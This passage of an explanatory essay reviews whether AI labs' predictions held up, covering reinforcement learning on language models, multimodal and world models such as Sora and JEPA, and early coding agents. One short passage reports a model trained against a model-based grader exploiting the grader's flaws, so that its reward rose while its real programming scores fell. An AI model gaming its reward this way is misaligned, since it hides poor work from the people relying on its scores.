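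The model also may not have discovered these habits by itself. Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages in its pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they ran the same kind of training on a small mathematics model released a month before o1. The RL-trained version scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard chat version, so RL seems to add something that the model could not have copied from o1.

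R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on edited examples and on human preferences. The whole second stage cost about $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of the underlying model's final training run at about $5.6 million, so RL added only about 5%.

The researchers also tried AlphaGo's method, in which a network guides a search through possible continuations, and it failed. There are vastly more ways to continue a piece of text than legal moves in Go, and they could not train a network to judge partial answers well enough. DeepMind got such a search to work in AlphaProof, which, together with a sister system, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that July. But AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in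 which a computer checks every step, so it can determine exactly what each move leads to, as AlphaGo could.

### Yao's argument about prior knowledge

RL succeeded here after failing on most of Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and browser tasks. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an influential explanation in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. An RL system has an algorithm, an environment to practise in, and priors, meaning whatever the agent knows before practice begins. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI's early plan added environments. Hardly anyone worked on priors, which Yao thinks turned out to matter most.

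The advantage formula shows why pre-training matters so much. A pre-trained model with a 15.6 percent chance of solving a question has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, perhaps by clicking at random, has a 0.016 percent chance of any success in 16 attempts, so it would almost always learn nothing.

But knowledge of language was not enough. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 with RL to play text adventure games. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to other games. A person playing a new game can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that there may be one in a locked chest. Yao concluded that an agent should be able to write down such thoughts before it acts, so that it can use what it has learned from text.

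In classical RL theory, this should make things worse. Yao compares it to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars, after someone has added infinitely many empty boxes. He argues that a model trained on a wide range of text already has some sense of which thoughts are useful, but admits that this explanation is incomplete.

DeepSeek's failures support the argument. The same kind of training did nothing useful for models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but worked on models with 32 billion or more. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists a 7-billion-weight model from the electronics company Xiaomi that scored 56.4 percent on AIME after RL, higher than the 47.0 percent DeepSeek reached in its own experiment with a 32-billion-weight model. Xiaomi had designed its pre-training with reasoning in mind. This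 fits Yao's view, since it suggests that what a model has learned matters more than its size.

Yao goes too far in suggesting that the algorithm may be "the most trivial part". *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran several published RL methods on a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but the rerun found no significant improvement, and only one of the methods tested gave robust gains. OpenAI Five is also a problem for Yao's view because it beat the Dota champions without any pre-training, though its engineers had supplied some knowledge by hand in the extra rewards they designed.

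An agent that became broadly capable without first learning from human text would count against the theory. So would evidence that skills learned by RL stay confined to the tasks a lab has trained on, because then priors would make learning faster without making it general.

### How far the gains scale and spread

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of training compute, and also with the logarithm of the time it spent on each problem. Amodei was describing the same pattern when he told Patel that RL was scaling as pre-training had, and he said Anthropic saw it across a wide variety of RL tasks. But when scaling is logarithmic, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute or time again. Patel also pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL. Outsiders therefore can't check Amodei's claim the way they could check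 Kaplan's formulas for pre-training.

The first gains were cheap because labs had spent so little on RL. By the figures above, DeepSeek could have increased its RL spending 19-fold before it matched the cost of pre-training. Labs used up this advantage quickly. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on RL for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. At that level, increasing RL tenfold increases the whole training budget several-fold.

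At first, the evidence that the gains spread to tasks without checkable answers was weak. DeepSeek tested an intermediate version of R1 before and after a round of RL on reasoning problems. Its AIME score rose from 59 to 74 percent, but on two tests of open-ended requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both of these scores rose sharply when DeepSeek later trained the model on human preferences. At OpenAI, human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

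RL can also use a second model to grade answers that no program can check, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's flaws. When this happened at DeepSeek, the reward kept rising while the model's programming scores fell, so the team limited this kind of training to the last 400 steps.

These measurements date from 2024 and early 2025, when labs were training on only a few kinds of task. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and he expects it to grow as the tasks become more varied. The independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This supports him, but it does not show that RL on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because pre-training improved over the same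 period.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks the labs are doing RL wrong. He explained why in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Patel. To him, knowledge is a prediction that an agent can test against what happens next. He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would write, but gets no feedback in training on whether that was the right thing to write. He concludes that the model has no goal, and that without one its knowledge cannot be a prior for anything.

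Patel was paraphrasing when he put the objection about Excel to Amodei. Sutton's main complaint is that the models stop learning once their makers release them. "Their weights never change," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), where he and his former student Khurram Javed discuss their new company, Oak Lab. He thinks an assistant that cannot keep learning about a particular person or workplace will always lack something basic, because the world is too big for anyone to teach it everything in advance.

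His claim that imitation cannot provide a prior is hard to reconcile with R1. Once RL begins, there is a right answer and a reward for finding it, and the models that had learned more from text were the ones that benefited. Patel made a related reply in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described imitation as RL with episodes one token long, and thought it obviously helps a model learn from real outcomes afterwards. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Javed has no objection to pre-training as long as the model keeps learning after release.

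The complaint that models don't keep learning after release is much stronger. Amodei answers that a model can learn from whatever is in its input, but this learning does not change its weights. Javed also asks who would produce the training data if all the labs' engineers went on holiday. Self-play never had this difficulty, because an improving opponent automatically supplies new problems. For R1-Zero, somebody had to collect the roughly 200,000 questions with known answers that DeepSeek needed.

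### Silver's bet on experience

David Silver takes the opposite view from Yao and has a great deal of money to pursue it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that a new generation of agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more. AlphaProof is strong evidence for learning from experience, but it also relied on human data at the start.

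Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train its AI without human data. Its investors Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company's first funding round, which also included Google and Nvidia, valued it at $5.1 billion, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the reasoning with AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert commentators took for a mistake. Human raters might have trained AlphaGo not to play it. This is a good argument against relying on human raters, but it doesn't apply to R1-Zero, whose reward came from a program that checked the final answer. A better argument for Silver is that AlphaGo Zero became stronger when DeepMind took the human games away. However, Go offered unlimited practice and an exact score at the end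 of every game. Ineffable would need to find something comparable for the rest of human knowledge, and if it succeeds, Yao's theory is wrong.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2025 Silver said that language models were constrained by human knowledge, and that going beyond it would take "a different type of method". Mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against this. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, when mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder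 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Some of these results also contradicted expert opinion, so models that begin by imitating people are evidently not limited to what people believe. Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI's models refuted it in October with a proof in Lean, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that a Claude model had found the core of another refutation with no human input.

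Sutton's answer to results of this kind, which he gave to Sequoia Capital, is that mathematics and Go are special because the system already knows what each step leads to, whereas in most of life an agent has to learn that from experience. He said he knew of no system that learns a model of what its actions lead to and then plans with it, though he allowed that one might exist. DeepMind's MuZero does this, at least in games. Also, OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof a day before the Lean version existed, so they probably had no checker confirming each step.

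But Sutton is right that a proof doesn't depend on how a customer or a chemical will behave, so these results are little evidence of whether RL works as well on problems that do. They also come from models that had both heavy pre-training and heavy RL, and no lab has published how its model would have done on these problems without the RL.

### The four tests

The early believers were right that RL would matter. Outsiders can rarely compare the same model before and after RL, but they can with R1-Zero, whose score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent.

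RL has not been sufficient by itself. Every leading reasoning model starts with training on human text, and the smaller models that DeepSeek tried first gained almost nothing from the same RL training. Pre-training was not sufficient either, so both camps of the late 2010s were wrong to think their own method would be enough.

The believers were too early, and they had the order wrong. They expected agents to learn to act first and pick up language along the way, but the method that worked put language first. Yao's attempt with GPT-2 shows how little could be done in 2019, even by someone who had the order right. They were also wrong about the setting, because they expected agents to learn by playing games against copies of themselves, and the models instead practised on large sets of questions with answer keys. Sutskever's point about opponents of matching skill still holds in a different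 form, since a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail.

None of the early plans estimated the cost of reinforcement learning separately, so there is no forecast to check. The first labs to add it to a finished language model spent very little on it, but it has since become much more expensive. Running the models can also be expensive. For example, o1 needed 1,000 attempts per question to raise its score on the AIME math exam from 74 to 93 percent.

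## Did AGI turn out to need images, video and world models?

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 practiced mostly on written questions. Many people at the labs had expected AGI to need sight and hearing as well, for three separate reasons. One was the belief that a model becomes smarter if it learns from pictures and sound as well as text. Another was that a single model should handle every kind of data and every task. The most ambitious was that a general intelligence must be able to simulate the physical world.

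Each of these beliefs can be true or false regardless of the others. A model could describe photographs well without being any better at algebra, and a company could build an excellent simulator of falling objects that can't answer questions about tax law.

### Sutskever's forecast and CLIP

In a short forecast for the newsletter The Batch (*Ilya Sutskever*, 30 December 2020), Sutskever predicted that in 2021 language models would "start to become aware of the visual world". He expected the next generation of models to create and edit images on request. He also hoped that training on images would help models understand text better, since people learn concepts from sights and sounds as well as from reading. He called this an unproven aspiration.

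Six days later OpenAI announced CLIP and DALL·E, two models that connected text with images. Sutskever must have known about both, so the part of his forecast about generating images came close to describing finished work.

CLIP learned from 400 million internet pictures and the text that accompanied them. One network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for each caption. Training made the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belonged together and less similar when they didn't. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, and CLIP had to find the right caption for each picture among them. To classify a photograph, a user writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and checks which one matches best. CLIP classified 76.2 percent of the photographs in ImageNet correctly this way, about as many as a standard network trained on 1.28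 million labelled examples. But it had trouble counting objects and telling apart car brands or flower species, according to The Batch's *Tell Me a Picture*.

CLIP is good evidence that text helps a model learn to see, but Sutskever hoped that seeing would help a model understand text. CLIP could not test that because it cannot generate text.

### How pictures and sound become tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so a lab that wants one model for text, pictures and sound must turn all of them into tokens. For DALL·E, a separate network divided each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and gave each square one of 8,192 codes. This reduced 196,608 colour values to 1,024 tokens. DALL·E was a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion weights. It took the caption as input and predicted the picture's tokens one at a time, as GPT-3 predicts words. A decoder then turned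 the tokens back into pixels.

Sound works in a similar way. Meta's EnCodec system compresses 24,000 measurements of a sound wave per second into 75 steps per second, and describes each step with a few codes from lists of 1,024. OpenAI has not published how its own models encode sound.

A model can take in pictures without the list of codes if it doesn't have to produce them. It cuts each picture into patches, and a small network converts each patch into the kind of vector the transformer uses for a word. With either method, the same weights then process both pictures and text, so people hoped that learning from pictures would make a model better at text.

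Pictures and video use a lot of tokens. For Gemini 2.0, Google counted 258 tokens for a small picture and 263 for a second of video. An hour of video therefore takes about 950,000 tokens, roughly the same as 700,000 words of English.

### Did seeing make the models better at text?

Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta studied this in 2023 with more than 250 training runs, using models of 8 million to 30 billion weights and seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and images. They found that two kinds of data can compete for a model's capacity or help each other, depending on the size of the model and the amount of data. A 30-billion-weight model trained on both speech and text clearly beat comparable models trained on only one of them. This supports Sutskever, though the researchers measured how well each model predicted its data, which is only loosely related to how well it reasons.

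OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives exam scores with and without image input, and these are less encouraging. GPT-4 got 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam either way. With images, it rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, but fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 on a school mathematics contest. Some of the gains probably came from seeing the diagrams in the questions rather than from better reasoning about text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together, only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code.

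To settle the question, a lab would have to train two models of the same size on the same text, add pictures to the training data of one, and compare the two on written problems. No lab seems to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

The strongest evidence against Sutskever's hope is how capable models became without images. OpenAI's o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics, though GPT-4.5 could accept images and o3-mini could not. DeepSeek's R1 also handled only text. Reinforcement learning on written problems improved reasoning far more than images had.

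One possible explanation is that text and pictures teach a model much the same things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT argued in 2024 that vision models and language models represent the world more similarly as both improve. If so, a model that has already learned from trillions of words has less to gain from pictures. But the similarity they measured was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

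### One model for everything

In October 2021 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, announced a plan called Pathways. He complained that the industry trained thousands of separate models for thousands of tasks, that most of them handled only one kind of data, and that they used their whole network for every request. Google planned instead to build one model for up to millions of tasks. It would handle text, pictures and sound together, so that the word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running would all activate the same internal concept. It would also be sparse, using only the relevant parts of its network for each request to save compute.

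PaLM (April 2022), the first big model Google trained with its Pathways software, handled only text and used all its weights for every token. Google was by then competing with GPT-3, and scaling a text model was the safer choice.

DeepMind tried the idea of a single model more directly in May 2022 with Gato, which had only 1.2 billion weights. Gato converted text, patches of images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into one sequence of tokens. It then learned to predict the next token, mostly from recordings of other programs performing the tasks well. The same network could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm.

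Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of the 604 control tasks DeepMind tested it on. Half of an expert's score is a low bar, as scoring some reward was in XLand. Transfer to new tasks was a more important test, and the results were mixed. The researchers held back four tasks, then showed Gato some demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped it learn three of them from fewer examples. On the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network trained from scratch did better. The researchers suspected that Atari's screens looked too different from the other data.

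Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's makers, responded to a sceptical article that month by tweeting "The Game is Over!" He thought that making such models bigger, faster and safer, with better memory and more kinds of data, would deliver AGI. That list is broad enough to cover almost any later advance, but as a literal claim about scaling up Gato, his prediction was wrong. DeepMind built a successor for robot arms, but its general-purpose models came from language models. The approach that worked was to start with a great deal of knowledge and add skills later, whereas Gato had hundreds of skills from the start but very little knowledge.

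The plan to put several kinds of data into one model did much better. Google trained Gemini, released in December 2023, on text, images, sound and video together from the start, and called this native multimodality. The older approach was to attach a trained vision network, often CLIP's, to a trained language model. Gemini 1.5, released in February 2024, was also sparse, which made it roughly the model Dean had described a little over two years earlier.

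GPT-4o, released in May 2024, shows the benefits of handling speech and text in a single model. In ChatGPT's earlier voice feature, one model turned speech into text, GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third model read it aloud. This took 5.4 seconds on average, and GPT-4 never received the speaker's tone of voice or any background noise. GPT-4o replaced all three models and answered in about a third of a second. This greatly improved how people could use the model, and it didn't depend on the model being more intelligent.

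### Sora and the simulation of the world

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI introduced Sora, a model that made videos up to a minute long from a written description. In *Sora*, the lab described it as a foundation for models that simulate the real world, a capability it believed would be "an important milestone for achieving AGI". Bill Peebles, one of Sora's lead researchers, put it more strongly, telling VentureBeat that Sora would help reach AGI by "simulating everything".

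OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explained how Sora works. One network compresses video in both space and time, and the software cuts the result into small blocks called spacetime patches, which serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. To generate a video, Sora starts with patches of random noise, removes the noise over many steps, and uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels. Because Sora uses a transformer, OpenAI expected it to improve with scale as GPT had. The samples OpenAI showed got much better as training compute increased.

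OpenAI argued that a model has to learn how the world works to predict what a video of it looks like, just as Radford's model had to track sentiment to predict reviews. Objects in Sora's videos often stayed solid and persisted after passing out of view, though nobody had programmed this. But the evidence was uneven even on launch day. The technical report listed a man leaving bite marks in a burger as an example of Sora's abilities, while the launch page listed a person biting a cookie without leaving a mark as an example of its weaknesses.

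Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested the argument later that year. They trained video models on simulated scenes of moving and colliding balls, where the physics is known exactly. Larger models and more data gave nearly perfect predictions for situations like those in training, but barely helped with speeds and sizes outside the training range. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. A model that had learned Newton's laws would ignore colour. These models were much smaller than Sora, but the finding is a serious problem for the idea that scale alone turns a video generator into a physics simulator.

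Sora became a consumer app in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the original model the "GPT-1 moment" for video and still described world simulation as critical for AI that understands the physical world. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45 percent. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, and a $1 billion investment that Disney had agreed to make fell through, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, but Sora's researchers kept working on world simulation for robots.

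### Brockman's reasons and Marcus's objection

Brockman explained the decision to Kantrowitz that April. OpenAI wanted to build a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those two. He called Sora's models incredible but said they were on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so OpenAI had to fund two separate lines of research. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it runs on the GPT architecture. He also thought text models would reach AGI.

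Brockman said that nearly every mathematically sound idea in deep learning gives pretty good results, and that the choice was about "sequencing and timing", not that video models had failed. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT, he answered "absolutely, yes". Money also mattered. Field (2026) reported in The Verge article *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that Sora seemed to use a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that it had fallen behind competing video generators.

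So the closure is weak evidence about whether AGI needs to simulate the world. But it shows that two years after calling simulation a milestone, OpenAI no longer thought video generation was urgent enough to fund ahead of its other work.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, contrasts Brockman's argument with one Gary Marcus made six months earlier. Marcus objects to using one model for everything. He thinks the mind consists of parts that work differently, and that predicting sequences is only a fraction of what it does. He would combine specialised parts, and his favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts molecular structures.

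AlphaFold is a good argument for building specialised tools, but it doesn't show that a general system must consist of them. A sparse model like Gemini 1.5 also has many parts that handle different inputs, but training decides what each part does, whereas Marcus would have people design them. Marcus was right that a single sequence predictor doesn't do everything well, and the labs let their models use outside software where it works better, such as Lean for mathematical proofs.

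The stronger evidence on simulation came in November 2026, when Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research and product groups. The company told Shao that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best way forward in robotics was to build on models such as Sora, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. The blogger O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports that in an Nvidia study an agent running Astra completed 74.8 percent of simulated handling tasks, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialised robot models. O'Shei also points out that simulated scores often fail to carry over to real machines, and that a robot can't safely wait for a distant data centre to respond. Still, robotics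 was the one field where OpenAI had said it needed the Sora research, and it changed its mind within the year.

### LeCun's opposing bet

Yann LeCun thinks the labs are taking the wrong approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will never get us to real intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and ran AI research at Meta for twelve years. In November 2025 he told Meta he was leaving, and his new company, AMI Labs, then raised $1.03 billion.

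LeCun's best-known argument compares how much data a child and a language model take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has taken in 90 trillion bytes. So a small child has taken in as much data as the biggest models, and LeCun concludes that most of what we know about the world doesn't come from language.

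LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child can learn. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and grow up just as intelligent. They do have touch, hearing and a body, so a weaker version of his argument could still be true, that intelligence needs some experience of the physical world.

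LeCun agrees with Sora's makers that AI should learn by watching, but he thinks predicting pixels is a mistake. A model that must predict every pixel in a video of a tree in the wind uses most of its capacity on the exact position of each leaf, which is unpredictable and unimportant. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), based on a 2022 paper in which he argued that a system that reasons, plans and acts needs a world model.

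A JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next. Let x be the part of the video the system sees and y the part it doesn't. An encoder E turns each part into a list of numbers, a predictor P estimates the list for y from the list for x, and training reduces the error:

error = ‖ P(E(x), z) − E′(y) ‖²

Here z holds extra information, such as the action a robot is about to take, and E′ is a second copy of the encoder. Since the system never has to reconstruct the pixels, the encoder can represent a tree without representing its leaves.

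This creates a problem that pixel prediction doesn't have. If the encoder gives the same list for every video, the prediction error is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A common remedy is to train only E and make E′ a slowly changing running average of it, which in practice prevents collapse.

Meta tested the approach in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to estimate the results of actions. Given a picture of the goal, the robot uses the predictor to compare many sequences of actions, makes the first move of the one predicted to end closest to the goal, and then plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts.

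That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, and it supports LeCun's claim that watching video can replace a lot of practice. But picking up a cup is far from general intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that a year later, new papers from LeCun's own circle found that current JEPA models remain brittle.

### How LeCun's predictions turned out

LeCun has made more checkable predictions than most critics of the labs, and those about the limits of language models have done badly.

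In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could easily answer questions about this. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but text-only models such as R1 can answer such questions too. LeCun was probably right that few people ever write the fact down. But he was wrong to think a model can learn only what somebody has written down, because thousands of ordinary sentences about moving furniture and spilling drinks make sense only if the fact is true.

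LeCun also made a more mathematical argument, that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token at a time, so if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 5,000 tokens, that is 0.7 percent. LeCun concluded in 2023 that such models were doomed. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models learned to do so, as when R1-Zero wrote "wait" and tried a different approach.

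In March 2025, Yann LeCun said on the Big Technology Podcast that scaled-up language models would have enormous memories but would not invent solutions to new problems. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. LeCun could answer that he had ruled out only "just" scaling, and that those models had also been through a lot of reinforcement learning. That is a fair defense of his general claim about human-level AI, but models first trained to predict text did invent the proof.

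One of his predictions is still open. In January 2025 he said that within three to five years, nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system, which puts the deadline between 2028 and 2030. So far, the labs rely on these models more than ever, and OpenAI now relies on them for robots too.

His claims about video held up better. When Sora appeared, he argued that making a realistic video doesn't require understanding the physical world, because a generator only has to produce one plausible video, while an agent has to predict the result of a particular action. The ByteDance experiments support this. His older complaint that machines learn physical skills slowly has also held up. Transformer notes that a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving for a licence, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have driven over 200 million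 miles, plus billions more in simulation.

### Genie and the world-model companies

Google DeepMind, by contrast, wants world models mainly as places for agents to practise. Genie, its series of world models, began in February 2024 with a system that learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The videos didn't record which buttons the players had pressed, so DeepMind made the network label each change from one frame to the next with one of only eight codes. With so few codes, each came to stand for something like "move left" or "jump", and a person could play the generated game by choosing codes.

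In August 2025, DeepMind's Genie 3 turned a written description into a three-dimensional scene that a user could walk through at 24 frames a second for a few minutes. DeepMind described world models as a stepping stone to AGI because they could supply agents with unlimited places to train. This addresses XLand's lack of variety but not the lack of usable rewards that held back OpenAI's Universe, since somebody still has to decide what counts as success in each new world.

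Genie 3 also has the weakness that LeCun would expect. Agents can walk and jump in its worlds but can't do much else. The start-up World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, observed that both Genie 3 and its own video model produce "what a viewer would see, not what is". When DeepMind put an agent called SIMA 2 into Genie 3's worlds, the agent's reasoning came from the language model Gemini, not from Genie 3.

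Investors have backed world models. World Labs raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another start-up, Odyssey, raised $310 million. In March 2026, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. The term is vague enough to allow this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says it has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

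The new companies still rely on the theory they set out to replace, that models improve with more data and computing power. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together, and says that the model improves with more training compute and should keep doing so. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" and need far more data. First-person video of ordinary chores is the most useful kind and is hard to find, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

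### Is there a world model inside a language model?

The dispute matters much less if language models build world models on their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and it did so using an internal model of the board. The researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to fit the new board.

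Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a worse result in 2024 with a transformer trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. It chose valid turns almost every time without having learned an accurate map of the city. The map they reconstructed from its behaviour included nonexistent streets running at impossible angles. When they closed 1 percent of the streets, forcing detours, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

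Both networks were small and trained on only one game or one city, so we can't assume that either result holds for a model that has also learned from maps, travel writing and code. The results do show that accurate prediction sometimes produces a world model and sometimes only a good imitation of one, and that researchers can find out which by changing something the model has relied on. Language models can control robots they were not designed for, which suggests that LeCun is at least partly wrong to assume they will always end up with the imitation.

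### The four tests

Sutskever was right that language models would learn to see, though his forecast was slightly early. DeepMind attached a vision network to a language model in June 2021, but good vision-language models didn't appear until 2022 and 2023. His hope that seeing would make models smarter has much less support. Images help with tasks that involve them, and robots need them, but there is little public evidence that they improve reasoning about text, and some text-only models have been among the best at mathematical reasoning. He didn't forecast how much computation images and video would take, and a second of video takes as many tokens as a few hundred words of text.

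The idea of one model for many kinds of data has held up best. Dean described Pathways as a sparse network that would handle text, images and sound together, which fits the models Google released from 2024 onwards. Brockman's main reason for dropping Sora was that developing one line of models is cheaper than developing two. But a unified design was not enough by itself. Gato had one in 2022 and was not very good at anything, and the later models also needed pre-training on an enormous amount of text, followed by RL. Dean's description of Pathways included no date or budget that could be checked.

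Whether AGI needs to simulate the physical world depends on what counts as AGI. DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical work, and a system could plausibly reach them through language models alone. Read literally, OpenAI's Charter includes physical work such as plumbing, which requires a machine to predict what happens when it turns a wrench, though it may not need a separate simulator to do so. Neither side of the debate has published a comparison of otherwise identical agents with and without a world model, so the question still lacks a direct test.

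Nobody has come close to general intelligence by training on video. Sora's makers expected that scaling up would make it simulate physics reliably, but OpenAI closed the product before that happened. LeCun's architecture has yet to produce a widely used system. But the companies betting on world models have had much less to spend. AMI's $1.03 billion is about 2 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone, so these companies' failure to catch up so far is weak evidence that they are wrong.

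## Did agents arrive when and how the labs said they would?

In 2025, the largest labs bet that a chatbot could do a worker's job once it could use software tools and keep going for hours without help. OpenAI had wanted agents that operate ordinary programs since its Universe project in 2016, but the new agents would already have learned from pre-training what a website or a spreadsheet is for.

### Five levels and a date

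OpenAI put agents in the middle of a five-level scale that it showed its staff in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions from an internal document. Chatbots (level 1) can converse, reasoners (level 2) solve problems as well as people do, agents (level 3) take actions, innovators (level 4) help with invention, and organisations (level 5) do the work of a whole organisation. According to PYMNTS, a level 3 system should be able to spend several days acting for its user, and OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and close to level 2. The scale had no dates, and Goldman asked where AGI belonged on it. But the order of the levels was a prediction that AI would be able to act for people before it could help them invent things.

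In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", as VentureBeat quotes him. The words "may" and "first" make the part about joining the workforce very easy to meet, since one useful agent at one company would be enough, but the part about companies' output is much harder. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, recalls that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave everyday examples, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

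Anthropic focused on coding instead, and released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The focus on coding doesn't seem to have been a long-held plan. Amodei told Patel a year later that AI had progressed about as fast as he expected, but that he didn't know whether he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software called a harness. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong tax. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes out some reasoning and selects an action, such as searching the shop's code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model selects its next action. Over the next few rounds, it might open a file, change a line and run the shop's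 tests. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

Shunyu Yao, who later argued that prior knowledge matters most in RL, helped develop this design. In 2022 he and his colleagues published ReAct, in which a language model alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions. Their best version finished 71 percent of a set of simulated household chores described in text, compared with 45 percent for a version that acted without writing thoughts.

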